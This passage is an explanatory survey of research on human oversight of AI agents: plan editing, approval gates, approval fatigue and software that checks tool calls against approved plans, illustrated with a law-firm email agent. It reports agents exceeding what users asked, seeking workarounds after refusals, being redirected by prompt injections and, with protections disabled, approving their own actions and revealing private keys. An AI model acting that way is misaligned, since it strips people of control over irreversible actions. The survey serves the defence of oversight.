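The user can then produce a revised plan, P′, in three main ways:

- In a direct edit, the user changes the graph by hand, for example by deleting a node or redrawing an arrow. The software applies these changes, Δ_DM, exactly and without the model: P′ = apply_ops(P₀, Δ_DM).
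- With targeted feedback, the user selects part of the plan, S₀, and describes a change in words, Δ_text. The model rewrites only that part, and the software joins it (⊕) to the rest of the plan: P′ = planner(S₀, Δ_text) ⊕ (P₀ \ S₀).
- With global feedback, the user writes a comment on the whole plan, and the model writes the whole plan again: P′ = planner(P₀, Δ_text).

The user can also ask the model to merge several nodes or split one. The model works out the changes, and the software applies them.

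If the lawyer corrects the address in node D by hand, nothing else can change. If they select node C and write "add a timeline", the model may rewrite C but has to keep its connections to B and E. If they write "make this faster" about the whole plan, the model may change anything, including the address.

Thirteen people from one industrial research lab tried AMBIPOM. Each worked through eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, starting from plans that could contain errors. They had to repair each plan and get the right answer. They used the full system for half of the questions and a simpler version, with only basic direct edits and global feedback, for the other half.

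Participants did slightly better with the simpler version, getting 71.2% of the answers right (37 of 52), compared with 63.5% (33 of 52) with the full system. Their plans scored 2.90 out of 3 for completeness with the simpler version and 2.81 with the full system, and a task took a little over eight minutes with either. The differences are too small to show that the extra features did harm, but there is no sign that they led to better plans.

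Participants' ratings help explain how they chose between the methods. In the simpler version, they rated direct edits 6.4 out of 7 for matching what they wanted and global feedback 5.6, but direct edits took more mental effort. One participant compared global feedback to "rolling a dice". Nobody called manual editing their favorite method, yet people kept returning to it for small repairs. Of participants' 178 written comments, 169 were exact instructions such as "split this node", so they mostly used ordinary language as a loose kind of programming.

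They also checked less as the sessions went on. Early on, many looked at intermediate results or redid calculations, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. The participants knew language models well and had said that they usually verify model output.

### Edits that introduce errors

When a model makes an edit, it may change things nobody asked it to change. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this in code. They took 400 working programs, put one or two small bugs into each, and asked models to fix them. Because they knew the smallest possible fix, they could calculate how far a model went beyond it:

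E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the program with the bug, G is the smallest fix and M is the model's version. The distance *d* is the number of small pieces of code that differ, as a share of the longer program's length. A score of 0 means the model changed no more than necessary. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both versions passed all the tests.

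The models' average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 when the request also asked them to keep as much of the original code as possible, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. That instruction is easy to add, so it is worth including in any request for a revised plan, although it doesn't solve the problem.

Small errors can also build up over many edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the best models of the time had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. A plan is usually much shorter than those documents, but a user who revises it through chat also relies on the model to edit text without corrupting it.

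AMBIPOM's developers, He et al., broke correct plans in 1,150 known ways and gave a model instructions for repairing each one. With global feedback, 97.3% to 100% of the nodes outside the repair stayed the same, depending on the type of edit. That is a good result, but even one unrequested change could be serious if it affects a step that sends an email.

Targeted feedback left all or nearly all of the other nodes alone, as its design requires, but often produced a plan that no longer worked. On the mathematics problems, where the researchers could run the repaired plans, 84% gave the right answer after global feedback and 54.5% after targeted feedback. For repairs that added a node, the figures were 86% and 12.8%. With targeted feedback, the model received only the selected part of the plan, so it could write a sensible new step that the rest of the plan didn't use properly. Giving it the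 whole plan raised the average for targeted feedback to 65.7%. In 28 of the 1,150 cases, the software could not join the new part to the old plan and reported a failure, which is less worrying because the user finds out before the run.

AMBIPOM's planner ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models write better initial plans. On the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini produced only 5.

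A person's edit can also break a later step. Suppose the lawyer changes node C to produce a Word file, but node E still attaches `summary.pdf`. If last month's `summary.pdf` is still in the folder, outside counsel will receive that old file and nobody will see an error message.

### Comparing versions of a plan

Unrequested changes are hard to notice in a new plan, because each step may look reasonable on its own. They are much easier to notice in a comparison with the previous version, often called a diff. Suppose the lawyer asks for a shorter summary and the model returns a new list. A diff marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign:

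```diff
- 3. Write a two-page summary as a PDF.
+ 3. Write a one-page summary as a PDF.
- 4. Email the PDF to outside counsel.
+ 4. Email the PDF and its source files to outside counsel.
```

The lawyer asked for the first change but not the second, which would send the client's papers to another firm. A less detailed comparison could miss the second change. AMBIPOM's chat shows how many nodes a revision created and which ones it added or removed. One participant in the study also asked for a visual comparison.

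Users can compare versions of a plan only if the tool keeps the old ones, which an ordinary chat doesn't do in any organized way. *Waypoint* numbers its plans, so a developer can comment on version 1 and check whether version 2 deals with the comments. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the idea in *Plover* to an agent that operates a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. They observe that a corrective message often leads an agent to regenerate its whole workflow and lose finished work. Plover revises only the remaining steps and shows the user the proposed change before the agent continues. The researchers reran 26 tasks that the agent had failed to complete alone, this time with a person making about two corrections per task. The agent fully completed 17 of them and partly completed 6.

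A tool can also have the model list changes instead of writing a new plan, which gives the user a record of each operation. In AMBIPOM's tests, this was less reliable than rewriting the whole plan. The model produced an invalid operation in 53 of 250 cases, and average accuracy on mathematics problems was 55.3%, compared with 84% for full rewrites. For now, it seems better to let the model rewrite the plan and use ordinary software to find the differences.

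A diff would have missed the lawyer's mistake with the Word file, because it would show the intended change to node C but not node E, whose text stayed the same. To find that error, software has to check whether every input still has a source, which it can do for a graph or a formal plan but not for a numbered list.

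## What people catch when they review a plan before it runs

A readable, editable plan protects people only if the reader notices what is wrong with it. Experiments since 2025 have mostly been discouraging. People trust flawed plans about as often as good ones and often approve actions they should have stopped. How the software asks for approval does make a difference.

### How an approval gate works

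Suppose the document agent has finished its summary and requests the email tool. A gate at that point works roughly like this:

1. The harness holds the tool call without running it.
2. The harness saves the state of the run: the conversation so far, the finished steps, and the pending call with its arguments. The lawyer may be in court until four o'clock, and the agent has to be able to continue from the same place.
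3. The lawyer sees a request for approval and accepts, edits or rejects the call.
4. The harness resumes the run. It executes the accepted or edited call, or gives the model a message that the lawyer refused.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners' permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another way forward after someone denies a request. If the lawyer refuses the email, the agent might try a file-sharing site. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated gate that returns each refusal with an instruction to find a safer path and not work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the model and escalates to a person.

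Reviewers may also fail to answer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a time limit for each approval request. When time runs out, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, which here means leaving the email unsent. The guidance also recommends that each request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the run's history.

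*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of gate in Amazon's agent service. In the first, the user can only confirm or reject a proposed action. In the second, a person can change the arguments or add information before the action runs.

### Which actions wait for approval

If the gate stopped the document agent at every file, the lawyer might face forty requests before there was any summary to send. Like Yocco, AWS therefore sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Here are its three tiers, with examples from the law firm:

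| Tier | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | low-risk, reversible actions, which simply run | reading a file in the matter folder |
| Notify | medium-risk actions, which run while the operator gets a notice | saving the summary to a shared drive |
| Approve | high-risk or irreversible actions, which wait for a person | emailing outside counsel |

A tool's name is often not enough to sort an action into the right tier. Emailing a summary to a lawyer's own inbox is harmless, but emailing it to the opposing side could damage the case. A good sorting rule therefore has to use the tool's arguments too, such as the recipient's address. If it puts an action in the wrong tier, the person who could have stopped the action may never see it.

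Designers can also make an action less risky. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favor drafts, dry runs and recycle bins. If the document agent leaves its email in the drafts folder, the lawyer can still delete it.

### Plan approval and action approval in Magentic-UI

Microsoft's research prototype *Magentic-UI*, released in 2025, has gates for both plans and actions. Its agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each step of a plan has a title, details and the name of the component that will carry it out. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes in a chat, or have the system write a new plan. The plan runs only after the user presses an accept button or types "accept". If the plan stops working, the system proposes another and waits for the user to accept it.

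Risky actions then go through an "action guard". The developers labeled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe" because it could open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether to ask the user.

The developers first tested the system with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Working alone on GPT-4o, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. Its accuracy rose to 51.9% when a language model played a user who had a human-written plan for each question, and to 42.6% when a stronger model played a user without one. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks with the first simulated user and 4.3% with the second. But the user with the plan also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. These results suggest how much a well-informed,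 attentive user could contribute, but not whether real people would be attentive.

Twelve real people, all familiar with agents, then used it for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, and they gave the system a usability score of 74.58 out of 100. Six thought they shouldn't have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan after requesting a change to it, although that approval lets users catch edits they didn't request.

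*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in what appear to be the same sessions. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve ticket comparisons wrong. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a log that listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

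Many of these errors arose after the user had approved the plan. In one aquarium task, the agent assumed that the user didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. A user can easily approve "find the ticket prices" without thinking about residency.

The developers also tried 24 attacks, including prompt injections and fake browser updates, and none succeeded against the default settings. When the developers disabled the protections, prompt injections got the agent to reveal private keys. They also got it to log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions, so an approval gate is useful only if the agent can't operate it.

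### Flawed plans that look right

The largest controlled test of plan review is still the Plan-Then-Execute study by He and colleagues. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and each participant worked through six tasks. Of the four groups, one could edit the plan, one reviewed each action before it ran, one did both and one did neither. Participants who reviewed actions could accept, comment on or replace each one.

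After the planning stage, everyone answered whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The researchers had scored the plans from 1 to 5 and counted trust as "calibrated" when a participant trusted a plan with a score of 5 or distrusted a plan with a lower one. The results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor review the actions are the easiest to interpret, because they all judged the same plans:

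| Task | Score of the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flight booking | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they were well organized and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

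The credit card plan usually worked, so trusting it was not unreasonable, and the study's measure is somewhat harsh there. Trusting the currency plan was a clearer mistake. That plan put two trades into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. Participants had learned about this limit in a tutorial, but most still trusted the plan.

Letting people edit did not improve calibration, which averaged about 50% in all four groups. It helped a little with the currency plan, where 10% and 13% of results were correct in the two groups that could edit, compared with none in the others. But people also damaged good plans. For the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% and 89% without editing to 75% and 82% with it. Over all six tasks, the group that did both reviews got 56% right, only slightly more than the 54% in the group that did neither, and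 participants found the extra work more demanding.

Reviewing actions helped more than reviewing plans when the agent made its mistake during execution. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who reviewed each action got 23% and 22% of these trips right, compared with 6% and 3% for those who didn't. Most of those who reviewed each action still let the wrong itinerary through. Across the study, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-scoring plan gave the wrong result, and in almost half of those the agent had filled in a wrong argument.

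The model is old, the tasks were simulated, and the flaw in the currency plan was specific to this agent. Better models write fewer bad plans, but their remaining mistakes may look just as plausible.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary study in which 30 participants judged plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a classical planner that was always right, and the other three were versions of a language model planner that were right half the time.

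On average, participants judged 1.52 of 2 plans correctly with the basic language model and 1.76 when it came with an explanation. The explanation stated whether the plan was right or wrong, and participants read it before giving their verdict, so an improvement was to be expected. It is more surprising that they still made mistakes. When participants could ask the model to revise its plan, they judged 1.38 plans correctly, and their trust afterwards was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the basic version. Neither difference from the basic version was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues reasonably worry that being able to revise a plan makes people less critical of the result.

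Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem when people reviewed finished runs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They found fewer errors with a flowchart of that process than with either of the other two experimental displays.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that frequent approval requests cause. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, can affect even the first request.

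Anthropic's earlier account of its auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. The same users rejected 39% of plans. Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would accept them, and a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Rejecting a plan may also just mean that the user wants a different approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

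Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made them worse at catching dangerous commands, but even fresh reviewers approved about five out of six, so showing people fewer prompts would not fix the problem by itself.

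Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted file did them no harm. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

In an earlier test, the classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, often because it treated a vague instruction as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

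*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had enabled automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

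Oversight by ordinary users can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they missed some actions because they had to watch the agent's written plan and its browser at the same time.

### One action at a time, or a batch

A reviewer who approves each action sees its actual arguments, while approving a batch, such as a whole plan or a standing rule, takes less attention.

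*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these approaches in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to decide whether to approve each action, and a second decided only on those that a model had flagged. The third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

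People who had to approve each action still let through 40.3% of the unrequested ones. That figure falls to about 32% without one action that many users would be happy with, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The group with rules blocked a share of unrequested actions that was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules decided nothing in advance, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

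Rules also saved little time. The group using them spent an average of 129 seconds, including setup, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything, but this difference is not reliable. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

Approving actions one at a time can also fail, because a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to something the user prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction misleads the agent into copying the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent later asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse. Someone who had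 reviewed only the original plan would also have missed the problem, because the planted instruction took effect later.

The best argument for limited batches is that people can give each decision more attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a simulation to argue that asking a reviewer who is getting tired more often can lead to worse decisions than asking less often. The paper didn't study people, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with its conclusion.

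Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people use an agent that either paused at a few points during the task or asked for confirmation only at the end. Pausing cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred it. When an agent goes wrong early, a user who checks only at the end has to redo everything after the mistake. The researchers placed the pauses to minimize the expected time spent checking, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. That makes sense for work that can be redone, such as a spreadsheet, but not for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

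It therefore seems best to approve reversible work in batches and irreversible actions one at a time. The lawyer could approve reading the whole matter folder and writing the summary at once. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with their most informative display took 33 seconds. At that rate, forty separate approvals for forty files would take 22 minutes, and the one request that matters, the email, would come last. A batch also needs clear limits, because a lawyer can judge "read the files in this folder today", but "handle the correspondence on this matter" could cover almost anything.

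### Asked, agreed, understood

When a firm reports that a lawyer approved an email, it may mean that the software asked the lawyer to approve it, that the lawyer agreed, or that the lawyer understood what would happen, and each of these claims requires different evidence.

A log entry showing that the software displayed an approval request is evidence that the user was prompted, but an entry that reads only "approved" isn't, because the user may have turned on automatic approval. Evidence that someone agreed must show a decision by an identifiable person, which is why AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, reasons and time of decision. There must also be some assurance that the agent didn't press the approval button itself, as Magentic-UI's agent did when run without its protections.

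Understanding is harder to establish. Hossain and colleagues measured it separately from agreement. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. Each person used one of four displays and also answered questions that tested their comprehension:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
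|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last display would show the user that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganizing it is less certain, because after statistical adjustment the estimated effect on harmful approvals ranged from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers in real use would also see far fewer harmful requests, so they would probably be less alert. Even so, the choice of display clearly matters, since people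 agreed to more than half of the harmful requests when they saw the short description.

A reviewer's confidence is poor evidence of understanding. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In Yan's experiment, all three groups reported feeling a high level of control, including the one that blocked the least.

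Reviewers can also put in visible effort and still miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely.

A firm that wants evidence of understanding has to test for it. Before the email goes out, it could sometimes ask the lawyer who will receive the file and what the file contains. It could also use Anthropic's method and occasionally replace a routine request with one the lawyer should refuse, making sure nothing runs if the lawyer accepts.

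## Holding the agent to the plan that was approved

Suppose the lawyer carefully reads the document agent's plan and approves it. The lawyer has approved only the text of the plan, and the agent generates most of its tool calls afterwards. Many harnesses run these calls without ever comparing them with the plan.

### How a run departs from its plan

The step "Email the PDF to outside counsel" does not specify an address. The matter folder may contain letters from two lawyers at the outside firm, one of whom has since left to work for the opposing side. If the agent emails that lawyer, it has still carried out the step as written.

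The environment can also change after the approval. The lawyer approves `summary.pdf`, a colleague saves a different draft under the same name, and the agent attaches the new draft. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem, because the file changed between the check and the use.

When a step fails, an agent makes a new plan. If an email to outside counsel bounces because the mailbox is full, a capable agent will look for another way to send the documents, and may find a private address on an old letterhead. The agent is still trying to do what the lawyer asked, but nobody approved sending a client's papers to a private account.

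Prompt injection can redirect the agent too. A letter in the folder might contain an instruction to send all summaries to a "records office" whose address belongs to a stranger. A fixed plan doesn't prevent this if the agent takes the recipient's address from that letter, because the approved step then delivers the summary to the stranger.

Only the planted letter involves an attacker, so a defense that looks for attacks will probably miss the wrong lawyer, the swapped file and the private address.

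### How well agents follow plans

An agent can fail a task because its plan was bad or because it executed a good plan badly, but most benchmarks score only the outcome. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, March 2026) separates planning failures from execution failures. It tested an agent on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest GameStop and setting it as the home store, and gave the agent plans based on experts' notes of the steps each task required. Even with these plans, the best of three models, GPT-5-nano, completed every step of only 38.5% of the plans and solved 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

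Much of this was clumsiness. With GPT-5-nano, about a third of the agent's actions changed nothing on the page. But about one in six took place outside the website named in the task. When the agent got stuck, it often ran a Google search or guessed a web address, and it sometimes took the information from a different site. Someone who had approved a plan for one website might well object to the agent using others.

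In another part of the study, the model wrote its own plan and could revise it once after a failure. The revised plans worked considerably better but matched the experts' plans less closely. For plans in the formal language PDDL, the share of the experts' steps that were missing rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Those steps may have been unnecessary, but if a person had approved the first plan, one of them could have been the check that person cared about.

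The success rates are out of date because they come from small, cheap models from 2025, and a language model judged the results. The tension between finishing a task and keeping to the plan probably remains, because a stronger agent is also better at finding another way to finish the task.

Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight variants of a plan. Without a plan in its instructions, the agent fell back on routines from its training, which were often incomplete. The standard plan helped it resolve more issues, and repeating the plan at intervals reduced violations. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Holding an agent closely to a plan therefore helps only if the plan is good, and people often damaged good plans in the experiment by He and colleagues.

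The results also depend on how "following a plan" is defined. Under the scoring instructions in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the evaluator judges how many of the declared steps the agent completed. Extra actions lower the score only if they replace or prevent a planned step. If the agent explicitly revises its plan, the evaluator scores it against the new version.

By that standard, a document agent that completed all four steps and also emailed the folder to a newspaper could get full marks. So could one that revised its plan to use the private address. The standard fairly measures whether an agent can carry out its own plan, but a high score doesn't show that the agent stayed within what a person approved.

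### Checking each call before it runs

A reminder in the prompt is only more text, and the model may not follow it. To enforce a plan, software has to act between the model's request and the tool. For the document agent, that would work roughly like this:

1. Software stores the approved plan in a form that code can check, where the agent can't change it. The entry for this task might allow reading files in one folder, writing one PDF and sending one email to one address.
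2. The model requests a tool call, and the software intercepts it before the tool runs.
3. Code compares the tool's name and arguments with the plan, and with any standing policy of the firm.
4. The software allows the call, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides.
5. The software records the decision, whichever way it went.

The system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) prepares its plan once per task, using only the user's request and the fixed list of tools, so text planted in a file can't influence the plan. Ordinary code then checks every call, which takes little compute and gives the same result each time. A slower reasoning model reviews only the calls that the code flags.

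Checking an agent's steps against a plan catches different mistakes than checking them against a policy. A policy applies to every task, for example "a person must approve any email that leaves the firm". If the firm's rules generally allow the agent to read other clients' folders, a plan limited to one folder would still prevent it. But a plan can contain a step that the firm prohibits, so it makes sense to check the agent's steps against both.

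In the last stage, the software should record refusals as well as successes. The policy service in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) stores each call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that links the request to its record. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent then changes the content and tries again, this time with a person's approval. If the log contains only the second attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the rule.

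### What the Aegis tests show

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source tool of this kind. After a developer adds two lines of code, Aegis intercepts tool calls in any of 14 agent frameworks. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including text in nested structures, and searches it for 22 dangerous patterns. In the paper's example, an agent supposed to summarize customer feedback reads a planted instruction and issues a database query that also deletes a table called `audit_log`.

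Aegis next checks the call against the operator's policies. It allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks policy violations, and holds high-risk calls for a reviewer, who sees the full arguments. The agent waits at most five minutes, so a lawyer who is in court could not review the call in time.

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks. It raised six false alarms among 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all for database queries with "OR" conditions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is not a good reason to leave calls unchecked.

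Yuan and colleagues compiled the 48 attacks from published techniques, and the tool's patterns cover mostly the same categories, so the result of 48 out of 48 shows that the filter works on attacks its developers know about. It can't show how often a new attack would get through, because the 48 weren't a random sample of the attacks that agents meet in use. Even if they had been, 48 successes in a row would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%, since 0.94⁴⁸ is roughly 0.05. The developers say that Aegis may miss new variants.

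The test set also leaves out mistakes made without an attack. An email to the wrong lawyer has the same form as an email to the right one, so pattern matching can't distinguish them. An operator could write a policy listing the permitted recipients, but the tests didn't cover whether Aegis keeps an agent to an approved plan.

The false-alarm rate may not carry over to other work either. Aegis also looks for personal details such as email addresses and social security numbers, which are common in legal files. Even if the rate stayed at 1.2%, an agent that makes a hundred calls in a task would set off about one false alarm.

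*AgentTrust* (2026) reports that its rules gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios from an internal benchmark. Another tool, Agent-Sentry, learns from past runs which sequences of actions are normal. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the tool stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful prompt injections on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through.

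Aegis can't stop calls that bypass it, and an approved tool may do something unexpected while it runs. For example, a PDF converter might upload the summary to an outside server. *AgentBouncer* (2026) addresses this problem for software engineering agents by checking the operating system and network requests a tool makes during a call. A denied request fails with a permission error, and the agent receives a note about the denial along with the tool's output. For the document agent, a similar check could let the converter write its file but not contact the server.

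### Grants for one recipient and one file

Interception software needs evidence that a person has approved a call. The simplest evidence is a click in the agent's chat window. A grant is stronger evidence because a system other than the agent issues and records it, and because it specifies what the agent may do and with which arguments. That system is usually an authorization server, which signs people in and issues permissions under OAuth, a widely used standard.

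In Zhao and colleagues' invented case, the firm has a policy called P-7. Every external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If anyone changes the file, the hash changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

One email in the case is sent as approved. At 10:02:11, the authorization server records that a user approved a grant for one address and one attachment hash. The agent sends the email three seconds later. The firm's mail gateway, the server that every external email passes through, delivers it a second after that and independently computes the attachment's hash. The address and the hash both match the grant. At least one would not have matched if a colleague had replaced the summary in the meantime or the agent had switched to a private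 address.

Two days later, the agent emails a file to a press address. The chat interface has recorded a confirmation under the user's account, but the authorization server has no grant for this email, so the email violates P-7. The gateway still delivers it because nobody has set up the gateway to check for grants. Zhao and colleagues recommend adding that check. Without the check, P-7 helps an auditor find the violation afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

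The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working on a rule for such cases. A July 2026 draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Each confirmation must correspond to a grant that others can verify with the authorization server. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with *AI Identity Management System*, which keeps the rule. The new draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

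The rule makes sense because the agent may be able to operate its own interface, as Magentic-UI's agent did when its developers disabled the protections. Under the July draft, the authorization server can instead send a request to the lawyer's phone, where the lawyer approves or refuses it without giving the agent a password. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the existing protocol for this poorly suits approvals that become necessary partway through a run. The document agent's request would be one of these, because the PDF has no hash until the agent has written it.

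An ordinary OAuth permission can also be much broader than the grants in P-7. It might let the agent send any email, any number of times. The July draft describes narrower "transaction tokens", which software can't reuse with changed details, such as a larger payment. Under the draft, each organization decides which details a person must approve, so the requirement to name a recipient and a hash comes from the firm's own policy.

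Asking for a separate grant for every email would bring back approval fatigue, so P-7 allows one grant to cover several documents for the same recipient. This is a sensible compromise because the lawyer decides once and the gateway can still check each file.

### Constraints, certificates and fixed programs

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) starts with a plan in ordinary language and uses software to take the model through it one step at a time. A few keywords have fixed meanings; for example, `FORALL` repeats a step for every item in a list. Before the first step, a model derives a list of constraints from the task. For a scheduling task, one might be that a meeting can't overlap with anyone's existing appointments. After each step to which constraints apply, one model call reasons about whether the output breaks any of them, and another gives a verdict.

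RunAgent, using GPT-4o, solved 81.1% of 1,000 calendar-scheduling problems, compared with 75.4% when the researchers turned off its constraint checks. GPT-4o alone solved 46.9% when it was given a plan to carry out and 58.3% when it had no plan. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the model treats a plan as a whole and doesn't reliably work through each step.

RunAgent would be a poor safeguard for email, however. It checks the output after carrying out a step, so it would detect a wrong recipient only after the email had been sent, and it usually responds by retrying the step. If a step keeps failing, RunAgent has a model complete it without further checks. This is reasonable for a scheduling puzzle, where a doubtful answer may be better than none, but an agent should not take an irreversible action when a check fails.

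Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a certificate for each important action *a*:

C(a) = (E(a), Q_r(a), Q_h(a), P(a), I(a))

- E describes the action and its setting, including where data is going and whose account the agent is using.
- Q_r contains decisions that the software around the agent made during the run.
- Q_h contains people's approvals.
- P holds what someone needs to replay the decision later.
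- I holds integrity data, such as a hash.

The software builds the certificate in five steps. It checks whether the action is admissible, opens a record, notes the assumptions behind the action, waits for approval where necessary, and records the outcome.

The most useful part is a label that shows whether the approval could have stopped the action. `pre_execution_gate` means that the software could hold the email until someone decided. `observe_only` means that the evidence arrived afterwards, so it doesn't show that the system could have prevented the action. Two other labels cover cases where different software was in control.

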